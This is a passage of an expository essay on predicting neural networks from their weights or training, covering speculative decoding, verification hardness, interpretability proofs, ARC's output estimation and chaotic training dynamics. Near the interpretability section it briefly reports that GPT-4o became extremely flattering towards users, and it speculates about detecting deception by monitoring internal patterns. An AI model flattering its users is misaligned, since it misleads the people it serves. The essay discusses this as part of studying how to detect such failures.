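For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, this limit is about 0.46. For 0.45 and 0.40, it is about 0.0015, roughly 300 times smaller. Sharma derived the limit for small models that guess a large model's tokens, but the derivation doesn't depend on how the copy was made, so the limit also applies to a pruned or quantised network. A rough copy is safe when the original strongly favours one token, but small errors can change the outcome when two are nearly tied.

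Distillation can shrink a network much further. Samarin, Krutikov and colleagues (2026) report in *LK Losses* that the small models developers train to guess a large model's tokens typically have 1–5% as many weights. These models are too small to match the large model fully, so the training objective determines which errors remain. Samarin and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with several peaks. Minimising the KL divergence, the usual objective, gave an overlap of 50.2%, while maximising the overlap directly gave 60.2%. When they trained small models to increase this overlap with six large models of between 8 billion and 685 billion weights, the average number of correctly guessed tokens in a row rose by up to 8–10%.

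### Speculative decoding as a measurement

Those small models are used in speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up language models. The technique also measures how well a small model predicts a large one's output, because the large model checks every prediction.

A small draft model first generates a few tokens, one after another. The large model also has to generate text sequentially, but it can check existing text in parallel, so it computes its own probabilities at every position of the draft in a single pass. It accepts the draft's tokens up to the first one it rejects, and supplies the next token itself.

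In greedy decoding, both models always choose their most likely token, and the large model accepts a guess only when it matches its own choice. If the models instead pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, the large model accepts a guess with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q, where p and q are the probabilities that the large model and the draft model give to the guessed token. After a rejection, the large model picks a replacement from the tokens to which it gives more probability than the draft model does.

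Suppose there are only two possible tokens, A and B. The large model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the draft gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The draft proposes A 80% of the time, and the large model accepts it in three quarters of those cases, so A is accepted in 60% of all cases. The draft proposes B the other 20% of the time, and the large model always accepts it. In the 20% of cases where the large model rejects A, it writes B instead. The output is therefore A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, which matches the large model's own probabilities. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that this guarantee holds however poor the draft is. A poor draft only makes generation slower.

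The acceptance rate in this example is 80%, the overlap between the two sets of probabilities (0.6 for A plus 0.2 for B). Acceptance rates under random sampling therefore measure how well the draft predicts the large model's probabilities, not the chance that two separate runs would pick the same token.

Meng (2026), in *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*, measured acceptance over long chains of thought. Meng ran a large model with 7 billion weights and a draft model with 1.5 billion on a benchmark of 500 maths problems, with the draft proposing five tokens at a time. On the first 100 problems, at a typical randomness setting, the average acceptance probability was 0.92. Each pass of the large model produced an average of 4.97 tokens, including the one the large model supplied itself.

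The draft model needs about a fifth of the large model's arithmetic and comes close to its probabilities on most tokens. This is a counterexample to the strong form of the efficiency argument, whose hypothesis ruled out easy approximations as well as exact predictions.

But speculative decoding as a whole increases the total arithmetic, so it is not a shortcut. In each round, the draft model performs about 15 billion operations to generate five tokens, and the large model then performs about 84 billion to process six positions. A round yields 4.97 tokens on average, so each token takes roughly 20 billion operations, compared with 14 billion for the large model alone. The technique is still faster because, as Samarin and colleagues explain, moving the weights in and out of memory takes longer than the arithmetic, and one pass moves them once for several tokens. It therefore needs fewer consecutive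 passes of the large model. P-completeness makes it unlikely that any method can drastically reduce the number of these passes in every case, but a fivefold reduction in typical cases is consistent with that.

### Where the draft goes wrong

Meng sorted the draft model's guesses by type of token. Numbers and operators had acceptance rates of at least 0.93. The draft model did worst on words such as "wait", "however" and "check", where a chain of reasoning may change direction. The acceptance probability for these words was 0.79, compared with 0.44 for a draft model of the same size from a different model family. Light additional training, including versions that put more weight on the uncertain tokens, didn't increase the number of tokens per pass.

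The large model's text was easiest to predict when the model had stopped making progress. With greedy decoding, on 46 of the 500 problems, it repeatedly checked its own work until it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. Acceptance during this checking was close to 0.99, and all 46 final answers were wrong.

With the spirals removed, acceptance didn't fall as the chains grew longer, at least up to about 8,000 tokens with greedy decoding and 12,000 with random sampling. Meng contrasts this with the results of Kumar and colleagues, who studied drafts trained specifically to imitate a large model, but only on short texts. Those drafts performed steadily worse as the text grew longer, and after about 20,000 tokens they provided almost no speedup. The length of text over which a draft stays useful therefore depends on how it was trained. Meng's results come from one large model and one set of maths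 problems, so they may not apply to other kinds of text.

Some systems get more speed by relaxing the check. Sharma describes rules that accept a guessed token if the large model gives it nearly as much probability as the most likely token. This allows longer runs of accepted tokens, but the output is no longer exactly what the large model would have produced.

### The same draft, two questions

Suppose a draft agrees with the large model on each token with probability 0.8, independently of all other tokens, and proposes four tokens at a time. The first guess survives with probability 0.8, the first two with probability 0.64, the first three with 0.512 and all four with about 0.41. As *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) sets out, the expected number of accepted tokens is the sum of these probabilities, which is about 2.4. The large model adds one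 token of its own, so the number of tokens per pass is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ = (1 − 0.8⁵)/0.2 ≈ 3.4.

The formula assumes that disagreements are independent, although real ones cluster at certain words. The resulting error is small here. For Meng's acceptance rate of 0.922 and five guesses, the formula gives 4.94 tokens per pass, close to the measured 4.97.

Suppose someone uses the draft model alone to predict the large model's next 100 tokens. The probability that all of them match is 0.8^100, or about 2 in 10 billion. On average, the draft model gets only four tokens right before its first mistake. Better draft models don't help much. In Meng's greedy runs, agreement was between 0.91 and 0.94 per token. Under the same assumption, the chance of 100 matches in a row is then between 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 500, and Meng's chains ran to thousands of tokens.

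After the first mismatch, the two texts diverge because each model continues from its own text. They may still reach the same answer to the maths problem, so the draft may be a good predictor for someone who only wants that answer, even when almost none of its wording matches. Acceptance rates don't measure whether the answers match.

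## Predicting a network from its weights

A draft model predicts what a larger network will write in one text. People also ask questions about all of a network's inputs, such as what share of them it gets right, or whether any of them leads to a dangerous output. Running the network on every possible input would answer these questions, so the amount of computation that takes is the baseline for any shortcut.

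Testing every possible input is feasible only for tiny networks. A network with 40 on-or-off inputs has about a trillion possible input combinations. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^25 possible five-token prompts.

In practice, people test a random sample. If a network makes no mistakes on 1,000 randomly chosen inputs, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.3%, whatever the size of the network. But this bound applies only to inputs chosen the same way, and a sample of this size would probably miss failures that happen once in a million inputs.

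### Checking every input is hard in the worst case

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that, for networks built from ReLUs (functions that replace negative numbers with zero), it is NP-complete to check whether any input can produce a certain kind of output. A problem is NP-complete if proposed solutions are easy to check and every other problem with easily checked solutions can be translated into it. Here, a proposed solution is an input, and running the network on it once shows whether it produces that kind of output. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method can solve every instance of an NP-complete problem.

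The translation is fairly simple. A standard NP-complete puzzle asks whether some choice of on-off values satisfies a whole list of conditions, such as "x is on, or y is on, or z is off". If 1 stands for on and 0 for off, the formula

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − (1 − z))

equals 1 when this condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. A network that adds up the results for 500 conditions will output 500 only if its input solves the puzzle. If the inputs can also be fractions, a few extra ReLUs can detect them. A fast way to find out whether the network can ever output 500 would therefore solve the puzzle too. Calculating a network's exact accuracy can be harder still, because it requires counting the bad inputs, not just finding one.

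Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham published similar results in 2024 for circuit discovery, the search for a small part of a network that accounts for some behaviour. They proved that many versions of this task are intractable for simple layered networks, in some cases even when an approximate answer is enough. Some less ambitious versions are tractable.

Like the P-completeness of Rule 110, these are worst-case results, and the proofs rely on specially constructed networks. Verification programs can do better on real networks, usually by checking only a small set of inputs. They typically check whether a network gives an image the same label after any change to its pixels up to a certain size. One of the leading programs, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower limits for each neuron over all these changes. If the limits are too loose to give an answer, it splits the problem into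 cases. Its developers report that it can handle image-recognition networks with millions of weights. Large language models have thousands of times as many, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

### A network that adds with trigonometry

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's algorithm from its weights. In one of the most complete examples, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113 in 2023. The network receives two numbers between 0 and 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37.

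Nanda's team found that the network converts each number into sines and cosines and then combines them using the identity

cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b)),

where a and b are the two inputs and w is a whole multiple of 2π/113. It scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct. With w = 2π/113, the closest wrong answers score 0.998, so a single frequency would barely separate them from the right one. The network the team studied in most detail adds up the scores for five frequencies. A wrong answer that almost ties at one frequency does badly at another.

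This explanation does not make the network's accuracy easier to measure, since a computer can already test all 12,769 possible inputs in moments. Anyone who wants the output for a particular pair can add the numbers. The explanation is more useful for predicting how changes to the network will affect it. It implies that the network needs its five frequencies and could do without the others, and the team confirmed this by removing frequencies one at a time.

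### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether understanding a network reduces the computation needed to prove how accurate it is. They wanted a guaranteed minimum for one network's accuracy over all its inputs. Most earlier verification work had proved either properties of small neighbourhoods of inputs or statistical guarantees about training methods.

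They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The 64^4 possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough to test them all. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of them.

Each network's attention step gives every number a weight, which is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number. A 40 therefore gets about 40 times as much weight as a 37. The network then copies the number with the most weight to its output. The order of the four numbers makes almost no difference, and neither does a direct path that carries the last number to the output without going through attention.

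Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network with this design. The second is a record of that calculation for one network's weights. The record makes up nearly all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in the calculation.

The longest proof simply tests every input. By their estimate it takes about 2^47 operations, or 140 trillion, and it gives the exact accuracy.

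A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Suppose the input is 12, 31, 50, 20. The proof checks simpler inputs that keep the largest number, 50, and the last number, 20, and fill the other places with copies of at most one other number from the original, such as 12 or 31. If the network gets all these simpler inputs right, it must also get the original right. The proof therefore only needs to cover combinations of three numbers instead of four. It also assumes the least favourable order for the numbers and reuses intermediate results. It takes 2^25 operations, about 4 million times fewer than testing everything, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.31%.

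An even shorter proof avoids going through all combinations of three numbers. It splits the calculation into parts that depend on only two numbers and assumes the worst case for each part. For example, it combines the most harmful effect the direct path could have with each possible largest number, although the two might never occur together. This proof took about 2^21 operations, but the guaranteed accuracy fell to 70.2%.

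| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Check pairs of numbers | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, without separating out averages | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The second strategy saves more work as the input gets longer. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be about 10^18 possible inputs, but still only 64^3 combinations of three values. The strategy is therefore a shortcut for this type of network.

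### What the shorter proofs lose

The last two rows of the table differ by one trick. Suppose a network's margin of safety is the sum of two quantities. The first is 0 in situation A and 10 in situation B. The second is within 1 of 10 in A and within 1 of 0 in B. The true minimum of the sum is 9. Minimizing each quantity separately gives 0 + (−1) = −1, which combines the first quantity's value in A with the second's value in B. The trick is to add the second quantity's average in each situation to the first quantity before taking the minimum. This gives 10 in both situations, and subtracting 1 for the remaining variation gives the correct 9. In the real proofs, the trick doubled the guaranteed accuracy with almost no extra computation.

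Such tricks require knowing which quantities vary with which inputs, and the explanation of the network helps with this. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs tended to explain more of the network's details. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter when the network fitted the explanation more closely.

They also found an obstacle that may be much worse in larger networks. The table that determines attention is the product of several smaller tables of weights. In the finished table, one pattern, that larger numbers get more attention, is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest, and keeping only this pattern causes little error. But if they simplify each of the smaller tables before multiplying them, the proof has to allow for all the small errors reinforcing one another. The resulting error limit is orders of magnitude larger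 than the actual error, so the proof guarantees nothing useful.

In the actual network, the errors don't build up like this, but the team knew no way to prove it without multiplying out the full tables. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small. If they are right, a proof may have to repeat much of the network's arithmetic even when the network's overall method is simple. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

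The experiments don't establish how far the method extends. The transformers had a single attention step and no feed-forward step, and their task was simple enough to describe in a sentence.

### Estimating an average without sampling

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded Gross and colleagues' project, has since worked on estimates of this kind. Its *Competing with sampling* sets out the aim of learning about a network's outputs more efficiently than by testing random inputs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) achieved this for networks with random weights, as networks have before training, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*.

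The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the simplest layered design, with n neurons in each layer. The inputs are random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The task is to estimate the average of each output over all inputs, given one particular network's weights. Sampling needs about n² operations per layer for each input, and halving the typical error takes four times as many samples.

Wu and colleagues' method starts with a description of how the inputs are distributed and calculates how each layer changes that distribution, without running the network on any input. A neuron adds up many weighted numbers, so over all inputs its total roughly follows a bell curve. If that curve has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average after a ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Each neuron's average total in the next layer is a weighted sum of averages like this one.

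Tracking only averages and spreads gives a rough estimate. More elaborate versions also track how pairs of neurons vary together and how groups of three or more make the distribution depart from a bell curve. All these quantities are called cumulants, and a cumulant's order is the number of neurons it involves. Tracking cumulants up to order K reduces the mean squared error to roughly 1/n^K, but each additional order multiplies the computation by about n.

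This calculation can be simplified in many ways, but a poor choice can make it inaccurate. Wu and colleagues treat a neuron's relationship with itself more precisely because it is much stronger than the neuron's relationship with any other neuron. When they removed this extra precision, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

They proved that for a fixed number of layers, the best version needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling to reach the same mean squared error. The proof applies on average over random weights, for wide networks and fairly high levels of precision. It also requires polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLUs, but experiments with ReLUs gave similar results.

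Among networks 256 neurons wide, the method did about 1,000 times better than sampling on those with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times better on those with four. On those with eight, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the programs often run slower than sampling because nobody has optimised them for real hardware.

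The advantage is greater for rare events. In one test, Wu and colleagues estimated how often a neuron's value would exceed a high threshold. With about as much computation as 5,695 forward passes, their method had a typical error of less than 30% for events that happen about once in 570,000 inputs. A sample of 5,695 inputs would almost always contain no such event, giving an estimate of zero.

### Deeper networks and trained networks

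In 2026 the Alignment Research Center launched a public contest to find better methods because its own "break down as the depth grows" (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). AIcrowd, which runs the contest with the center, lists a prize pool of $100,000. Contestants write a program that receives a random network's weights and must estimate the average value of each neuron in the last layer within a fixed computing budget. The program may use sampling.

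*Everything we tried*, a September 2026 account by the contestant 504aldo, describes the second phase in detail. The networks had 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, and the budget allowed about 65,000 forward passes. Wu and colleagues' third-order method would have needed almost four times that budget. 504aldo found a version that used only a quarter of it. Its score, the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, was about 200 times better than that of plain sampling, enough for about tenth place. According to 504aldo, refined forms of sampling had won the first phase. These are the contestant's own figures from before the final evaluation, but they suggest that methods like Wu and colleagues' can work in deeper networks if the layers are wide enough.

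504aldo also listed 25 ideas that had failed. Every ReLU layer creates new departures from a bell curve, and later layers pass them on. Leaving out one layer's contribution roughly quadrupled the error. The effects of early layers still matter at the end of the network, unlike the differences that soon die out in Rule 146.

None of these results applies to trained networks. The methods start from a bell curve and add the largest corrections expected in a random network. Training can make other, very specific corrections important, and the methods would need a way to identify which ones to track. The Alignment Research Center suggests giving them extra information, updated at every step of training, but has not yet shown that this works.

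Wu and colleagues nevertheless conjecture that an analysis of the weights can match or beat any method of estimation, including sampling, if it can also use the record of how training produced those weights. If so, one could, for example, estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. They call the conjecture bold and propose testing it on other problems, including the average behaviour of cellular automata. Even if it is true, many processes could still be irreducible, because the conjecture concerns averages and an analysis that only matched sampling would not save any computation.

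### The case against simple explanations

Some researchers argue that no explanation simple enough to be useful can describe a powerful network. Rao (2025) makes this argument in *The Limits of AI Explainability* using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the network. Under his "Complexity Gap Theorem", an explanation whose shortest program is significantly shorter than the network's must give a different output from the network for at least one input.

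To prove this by contradiction, suppose the explanation gives the same output as the network for every input. The explanation's program then also computes the network's function, so the network's shortest program is no longer than the explanation's. This contradicts the assumption that the network's shortest program is longer.

The theorem is correct, but it concerns the length of programs, not their running time, so it doesn't rule out exact shortcuts such as Rule 90's formula. The theorem also guarantees only one wrong output, which might occur on an input nobody will ever use.

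Rao gives a much stronger result for random functions, which assign yes or no to each input by coin toss. The proof shows that any explanation up to about 18% of the length of the full table of answers will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs, which is a severe limit. Rao claims the same for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, but that can't be right. A program could store the first 60% of the table, answer "no" to everything else, and be wrong on only about 20% of the inputs.

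Trained networks, however, are very different from random functions. Their weights describe them in far fewer bits than a table of all their answers would. A network with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up 112 billion bits, while the answer table for a random function with only 40 on-off inputs takes up about 1.1 trillion.

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, goes further. Cheng cites Rao's theorem, as well as Wolfram's view that machine learning restricted to what people can understand would lose access to the power of irreducible computation. But his own argument is based on expert systems, programs that researchers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. It goes as follows:

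1. Suppose people could fully explain a large language model (LLM).
2. There would then be a set of human-readable rules describing everything it does.
3. That set of rules would amount to an expert system.
4. Expert systems have turned out to be much less capable than LLMs.
5. The rules therefore can't describe everything the LLM does, which contradicts the assumption.

The weak point is the fourth step. The history of expert systems shows only what specialists could put into words and programmers could write down, not what rules, possibly billions of them, someone might extract from a trained network. Cheng could reply that nobody can read billions of rules, but that would be a limit of human reading, not of rules themselves.

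The conclusion that the valuable capabilities are exactly the unexplainable ones doesn't follow either. Even if a complete explanation is impossible, the unexplained part may be worthless. The network that adds modulo 113 has one useful ability, and trigonometry explains it. Cheng argues that written rules are discrete, while skills depend on many continuous quantities that all affect one another. But trigonometric identities are written rules about continuous quantities. Cheng does accept that partial explanations are useful, especially for finding dangerous blind spots.

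In their 2025 essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued on more practical grounds that years of research had produced few useful results, and that a large network may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They recommended studying broader patterns of activity inside networks instead of individual mechanisms. This approach is compatible with predicting a network from its internals, but it assumes that a coarser summary will work better.

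### When wrong predictions matter

Whether an explanation can be wrong on some inputs and still be useful depends on the question. The sentence "it outputs the largest number" describes Gross and colleagues' transformers well, but it is wrong on about 0.08% of inputs, or roughly 13,000 out of 16.8 million. Rao's theorem implies that a description this short will have exceptions. They hardly matter for judging how accurate the network is, but the sentence is useless for finding out when the network fails, because it predicts no failures.

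Rao also finds that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate for a limited range of inputs. Choosing that range is difficult in safety work, because the most dangerous failures may occur in situations nobody expected. This is why Wu and colleagues are interested in rare events. Ordinary training on samples might never include a disastrous event, so the network would not learn to avoid it.

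The worst-case theorems also don't establish how hard it is to analyse the networks that training produces. One could probably build a network that hides a behaviour so well that no feasible analysis could find it, much as encryption hides a message, but it doesn't follow that ordinary training creates such networks. Similarly, no algorithm can check every computer program for errors, yet engineers have proved that certain operating-system kernels meet their specifications.

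A useful explanation also does not have to cover every neuron. Engineers can calculate whether a bridge will stand without tracking the crystals in its steel, because a few measurable properties summarise the crystals' effects on the whole structure. If large networks have a similar separation between small-scale and large-scale behaviour, researchers might be able to detect deception by monitoring a few high-level patterns. This is plausible but not yet established.

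Potts (2025) argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, which Potts takes as another reason for optimism about networks. Full access helps with experiments, since researchers can change any weight and run the network again, but it doesn't guarantee that a simple explanation exists. Rule 30 is also closed, deterministic and man-made, and nobody has found a formula for its centre column.

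Results for large language models are mixed. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method that produces a diagram of the internal features that contributed to a model's next token for a given prompt. By their own judgement, the diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each diagram explains the response to a single prompt, so even a perfect success rate would not let them predict the model's responses to all inputs.

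Potts concedes that interpretability has had no clear success in AI safety. He cites GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely flattering towards its users in 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and as far as the public knows, no analysis of its internals helped to detect or fix it. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely mainly on large teams of people and AI systems trying to provoke failures. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects these tests to become less reliable as the stakes rise.

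## A training run: unpredictable weights and predictable averages

A network's weights come from a training run, which is a long computation. Each update requires a forward pass and a backward pass, which computes how every weight affects the loss. The two passes take about six operations per weight for each token, so training a model with 7 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens takes roughly 8 × 10^22 operations. The updates must happen in order, because each one starts from the weights the previous one produced. A shortcut would be a way to compute the final weights, or some fact about them, with far less work.

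### Wolfram's minimal models

Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) replaces neural networks with systems simple enough to draw. Its main example is the rule array, a cellular automaton in which each cell can follow a different rule at each step. In one version, every position uses either Rule 4 or Rule 146, and this choice serves as a weight. The goal is a pattern that starts from one black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. Training changes the rule at one random position at a time and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse.

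This procedure easily reached the goal. Different sequences of random changes produced different arrays, most of which looked jumbled. Wolfram could build a simple solution by hand, with Rule 146 at a single well-chosen position, but random changes usually didn't produce it. After 50,000 changes, other arrays could compute a simple mathematical function, again with no mechanism he could identify.

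He concludes that training picks out, from a huge supply of complicated computations, one that happens to give the right results, rather than assembling a mechanism. He compares this to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where only the shapes of the stones explain the wall's pattern. In his view, irreducibility makes training possible because it supplies varied behaviour and makes the effects of changes random enough that training rarely gets stuck, but it also rules out any "general narrative explanation" of what a trained system does.

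In support of this, Wolfram used ordinary engineering methods to build arrays that compute the update tables of Rules 30 and 110. These arrays were easy to follow but larger than the ones training found. If this holds generally, a system that people can understand has to be larger than one that only has to work.

The evidence is still mostly pictures of small systems, and a complicated picture can have a simple formula, as Rule 90's does. The outcome also depended on how Wolfram trained the arrays. When he started from a uniform array and always made the best available change instead of a random one, he got a slow but orderly solution to one of the lifetime problems. The same method got stuck when the task was to learn a function. Gradient descent, which also follows the steepest way down, produced the network that adds modulo 113 with trigonometry, and people worked out its mechanism. Wolfram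 has not shown that most trained systems just happen to work, though some may. Even if the final system has no explanation, it doesn't follow that predicting it requires every step of training.

### The claim that learning has no shortcut

Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, apply irreducibility to training more directly. They defend neural networks as models of the brain, and write that there is "likely no shortcut" around the repeated steps by which networks learn and process information. They compare networks with Rule 110 and with Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton. The rules of both fit on half a sticky note, but their behaviour after many steps is unpredictable. They argue that if the brain is similar, only another complicated step-by-step process can model it.

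They cite a proof of unpredictability for recurrent networks, which feed their activity back in as input. But a recurrent network, like Rule 110, can run for any number of steps, while a training run stops after a fixed number. They also write that no mathematical model gives the final result without going through the steps. This is roughly true of the networks neuroscientists use, but researchers had published exact solutions for simpler networks by 2014.

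Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, ask why researchers who can observe every step of training still don't understand it. They blame three features that training shares with complex systems in nature:

- **Sensitivity to the starting weights.** Developers draw these at random from a chosen distribution. In one case that Stein and Raidl cite, changing a single parameter of the distribution decided whether a network learned at all. In another, it changed the error rate on test data by up to 12 percentage points.
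- **Feedback.** The update to each weight depends on the gradient, and the gradient depends on all the weights. In nature, such loops often make it impossible to derive a formula for a system's detailed behaviour.
- **Sensitivity to the data.** In one experiment, a change to a single training image, too small for people to see, flipped a network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images. The order in which a network sees its examples can also affect how fast and how well it learns.

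Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity "may be irreducible", meaning that nobody could remove it without changing how networks learn. This is different from computational irreducibility, and they leave open whether ideas from computer science, such as computational complexity, apply to their question. Their examples show that even experts often can't guess the effect of a setting before they try it. The argument from feedback is weaker, because some systems with feedback have exact solutions, including a small network described below. In their example of predators and prey, researchers have usable equations for the sizes of the two populations, though not for individual hunts. Stein and Raidl suggest that coarse-graining might similarly give a simpler description of training.

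### Changing a single weight

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how sensitive training is to tiny changes. They trained a network partway, made two copies, altered one slightly and finished training both. The copies saw the same data in the same order, and all other randomness was identical, so any difference at the end came from the alteration.

Two networks can have different weights and still be variants of one solution. To check for this, Kwok and colleagues measured how far the loss rose along a straight line from one copy's weights to the other's, a rise they call a barrier. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and should leave the input unchanged. It does so when a = b = 1 and also when a = b = −1. Halfway between these solutions, both weights are zero, so the network always outputs zero and the loss is high. There is therefore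 a barrier between the two solutions even though they compute the same function.

Early in training, changing one weight was enough to send the copies to different solutions. This sensitivity faded quickly, and later in training only a larger change could separate them. Training was more stable in wider or shallower networks, and when the learning rate (the step size η) rose more gradually at the start, but some early sensitivity always remained. Networks that had already been trained on another task were orders of magnitude more stable, though for some language models more of this prior training reduced stability.

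The title refers to chaos, but the distance between the copies did not show the exponential growth of textbook chaos. Sensitivity, like chaos, isn't the same as irreducibility, but it limits what predicting the final weights could mean. Processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Unless developers prevent this, even repeating a whole training run can produce different weights.

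### The boundary between success and failure

If the learning rate is too high, each update overshoots and the loss can grow without limit. A fractal boundary, rather than a simple threshold, can separate the learning rates that work from those that don't. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, mapped this boundary for a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and 272 weights. He gave each of the two layers its own learning rate and kept everything else fixed, including the starting weights. Each image of the boundary covers a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 pairs of learning rates, with one training run of 500 or 1,000 steps per pair.

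He then zoomed in on the boundary by a factor of two about 50 times, and more detail kept appearing over more than ten orders of magnitude. The boundary was fractal in all six set-ups he tried, including a network with no nonlinear functions and one trained on a small random batch of examples at each step. A smooth curve has a fractal dimension of 1, and a curve so crinkled that it fills an area has a dimension of 2. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), a search for similar boundaries in transformers, reports that Sohl-Dickstein's estimates ranged from 1.17 to 1.98.

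Near such a boundary, the results of two runs are little help in predicting a run with a learning rate in between. This rules out prediction by interpolation, but not by some other method that takes fewer than 500 steps. Far from the boundary the result is easy to predict, but developers can't simply stay there because the best settings are typically close to the edge of instability, as Sohl-Dickstein points out. He also notes that if only the last layer learns, training amounts to linear regression, which has an exact formula and no fractal boundary.

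### Why repeated runs score about the same

Networks with very different weights can be equally accurate. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) studied repeated training runs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled images. Accuracy on the test images varied substantially from run to run, but Jordan estimated that accuracy on the full population that the test images came from hardly varied. Each run gets a somewhat different set of borderline images wrong, and an error on one image is approximately independent of errors on others, so the differences cancel out over enough images.

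When there are only two possible labels, one can calculate how much the test score will vary. Suppose that a share q of all runs label a certain image "cat" and the rest label it "dog". Jordan's analysis uses an earlier finding that networks are calibrated across runs, which means that about a share q of such images really are cats. The average error rate on these images is therefore

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

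For any one of these images, the variance of whether a run classifies it correctly is q(1 − q), exactly half the error rate on these images. If errors on different images are independent, the variance of the accuracy on n test images is e/(2n), where e is the overall error rate. With an error rate of 10% and 10,000 test images, the standard deviation is about 0.22 percentage points.

One finished run can therefore be used to predict precisely the accuracy of another run with the same settings, without doing any of the second run's computation. It doesn't help predict the accuracy of the first run or of runs with new settings. It is also a poor guide to how another run will classify individual borderline images, since those answers may vary almost at random between runs.

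### A training run with an exact solution

Some training runs have a shortcut as complete as Rule 90's. The simplest case is the network that multiplies its input x by a and then by b. Its output is abx, and suppose the correct output is sx. If the average of x² is 1, the loss is ½(s − ab)². When the steps are very small, gradient descent follows the equations

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab),

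where t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Each weight's rate of change depends on the other weight, so this network has the kind of feedback that Stein and Raidl describe.

If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, because their equations are then identical. Let u be the product ab, which is all that affects the output. Since a² and b² both equal u,

du/dt = a(db/dt) + b(da/dt) = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u).

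This is the equation for a population that grows until it reaches the limit of its food supply. Dividing both sides by u(s − u) and integrating gives

ln(u/(s − u)) = 2st + constant.

If u starts at u₀, it follows that

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st)).

The network is halfway to its target when (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st) equals 1, at t = ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s). For s = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, this is ln(999)/2, or about 3.45. With a learning rate of 0.001, gradient descent takes about 3,450 steps to get there. The formula takes a single calculation for any step, including the billionth.

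Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that larger linear networks can behave like many separate copies of this equation, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* recounts. This requires uncorrelated inputs with equal variance and starting weights aligned with the task. Each component of the task then has its own value of s. A component with s = 0.5 reaches its halfway point at t = ln(499), about 6.21. At t = 3.45, when a component with s = 1 is half learned, the weaker one is 6% of the way to its target. The network therefore learns components with larger s first. Nonlinear networks have no such formula in general, but they also often learn simpler functions before more complicated ones.

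Even here, the product u is easier to predict than the weights. If a and b both start at 0.001, they end up at √s. Lowering both starting values by 0.002, to −0.001, makes them end up at −√s instead, but u is the same at every moment in both runs.

The formula also depends on small steps. Sohl-Dickstein found a fractal boundary for a linear network, among others, but his experiments included learning rates large enough to make training fail. Linear networks also can't work as language models, because they can compute only linear functions.

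### Very wide networks

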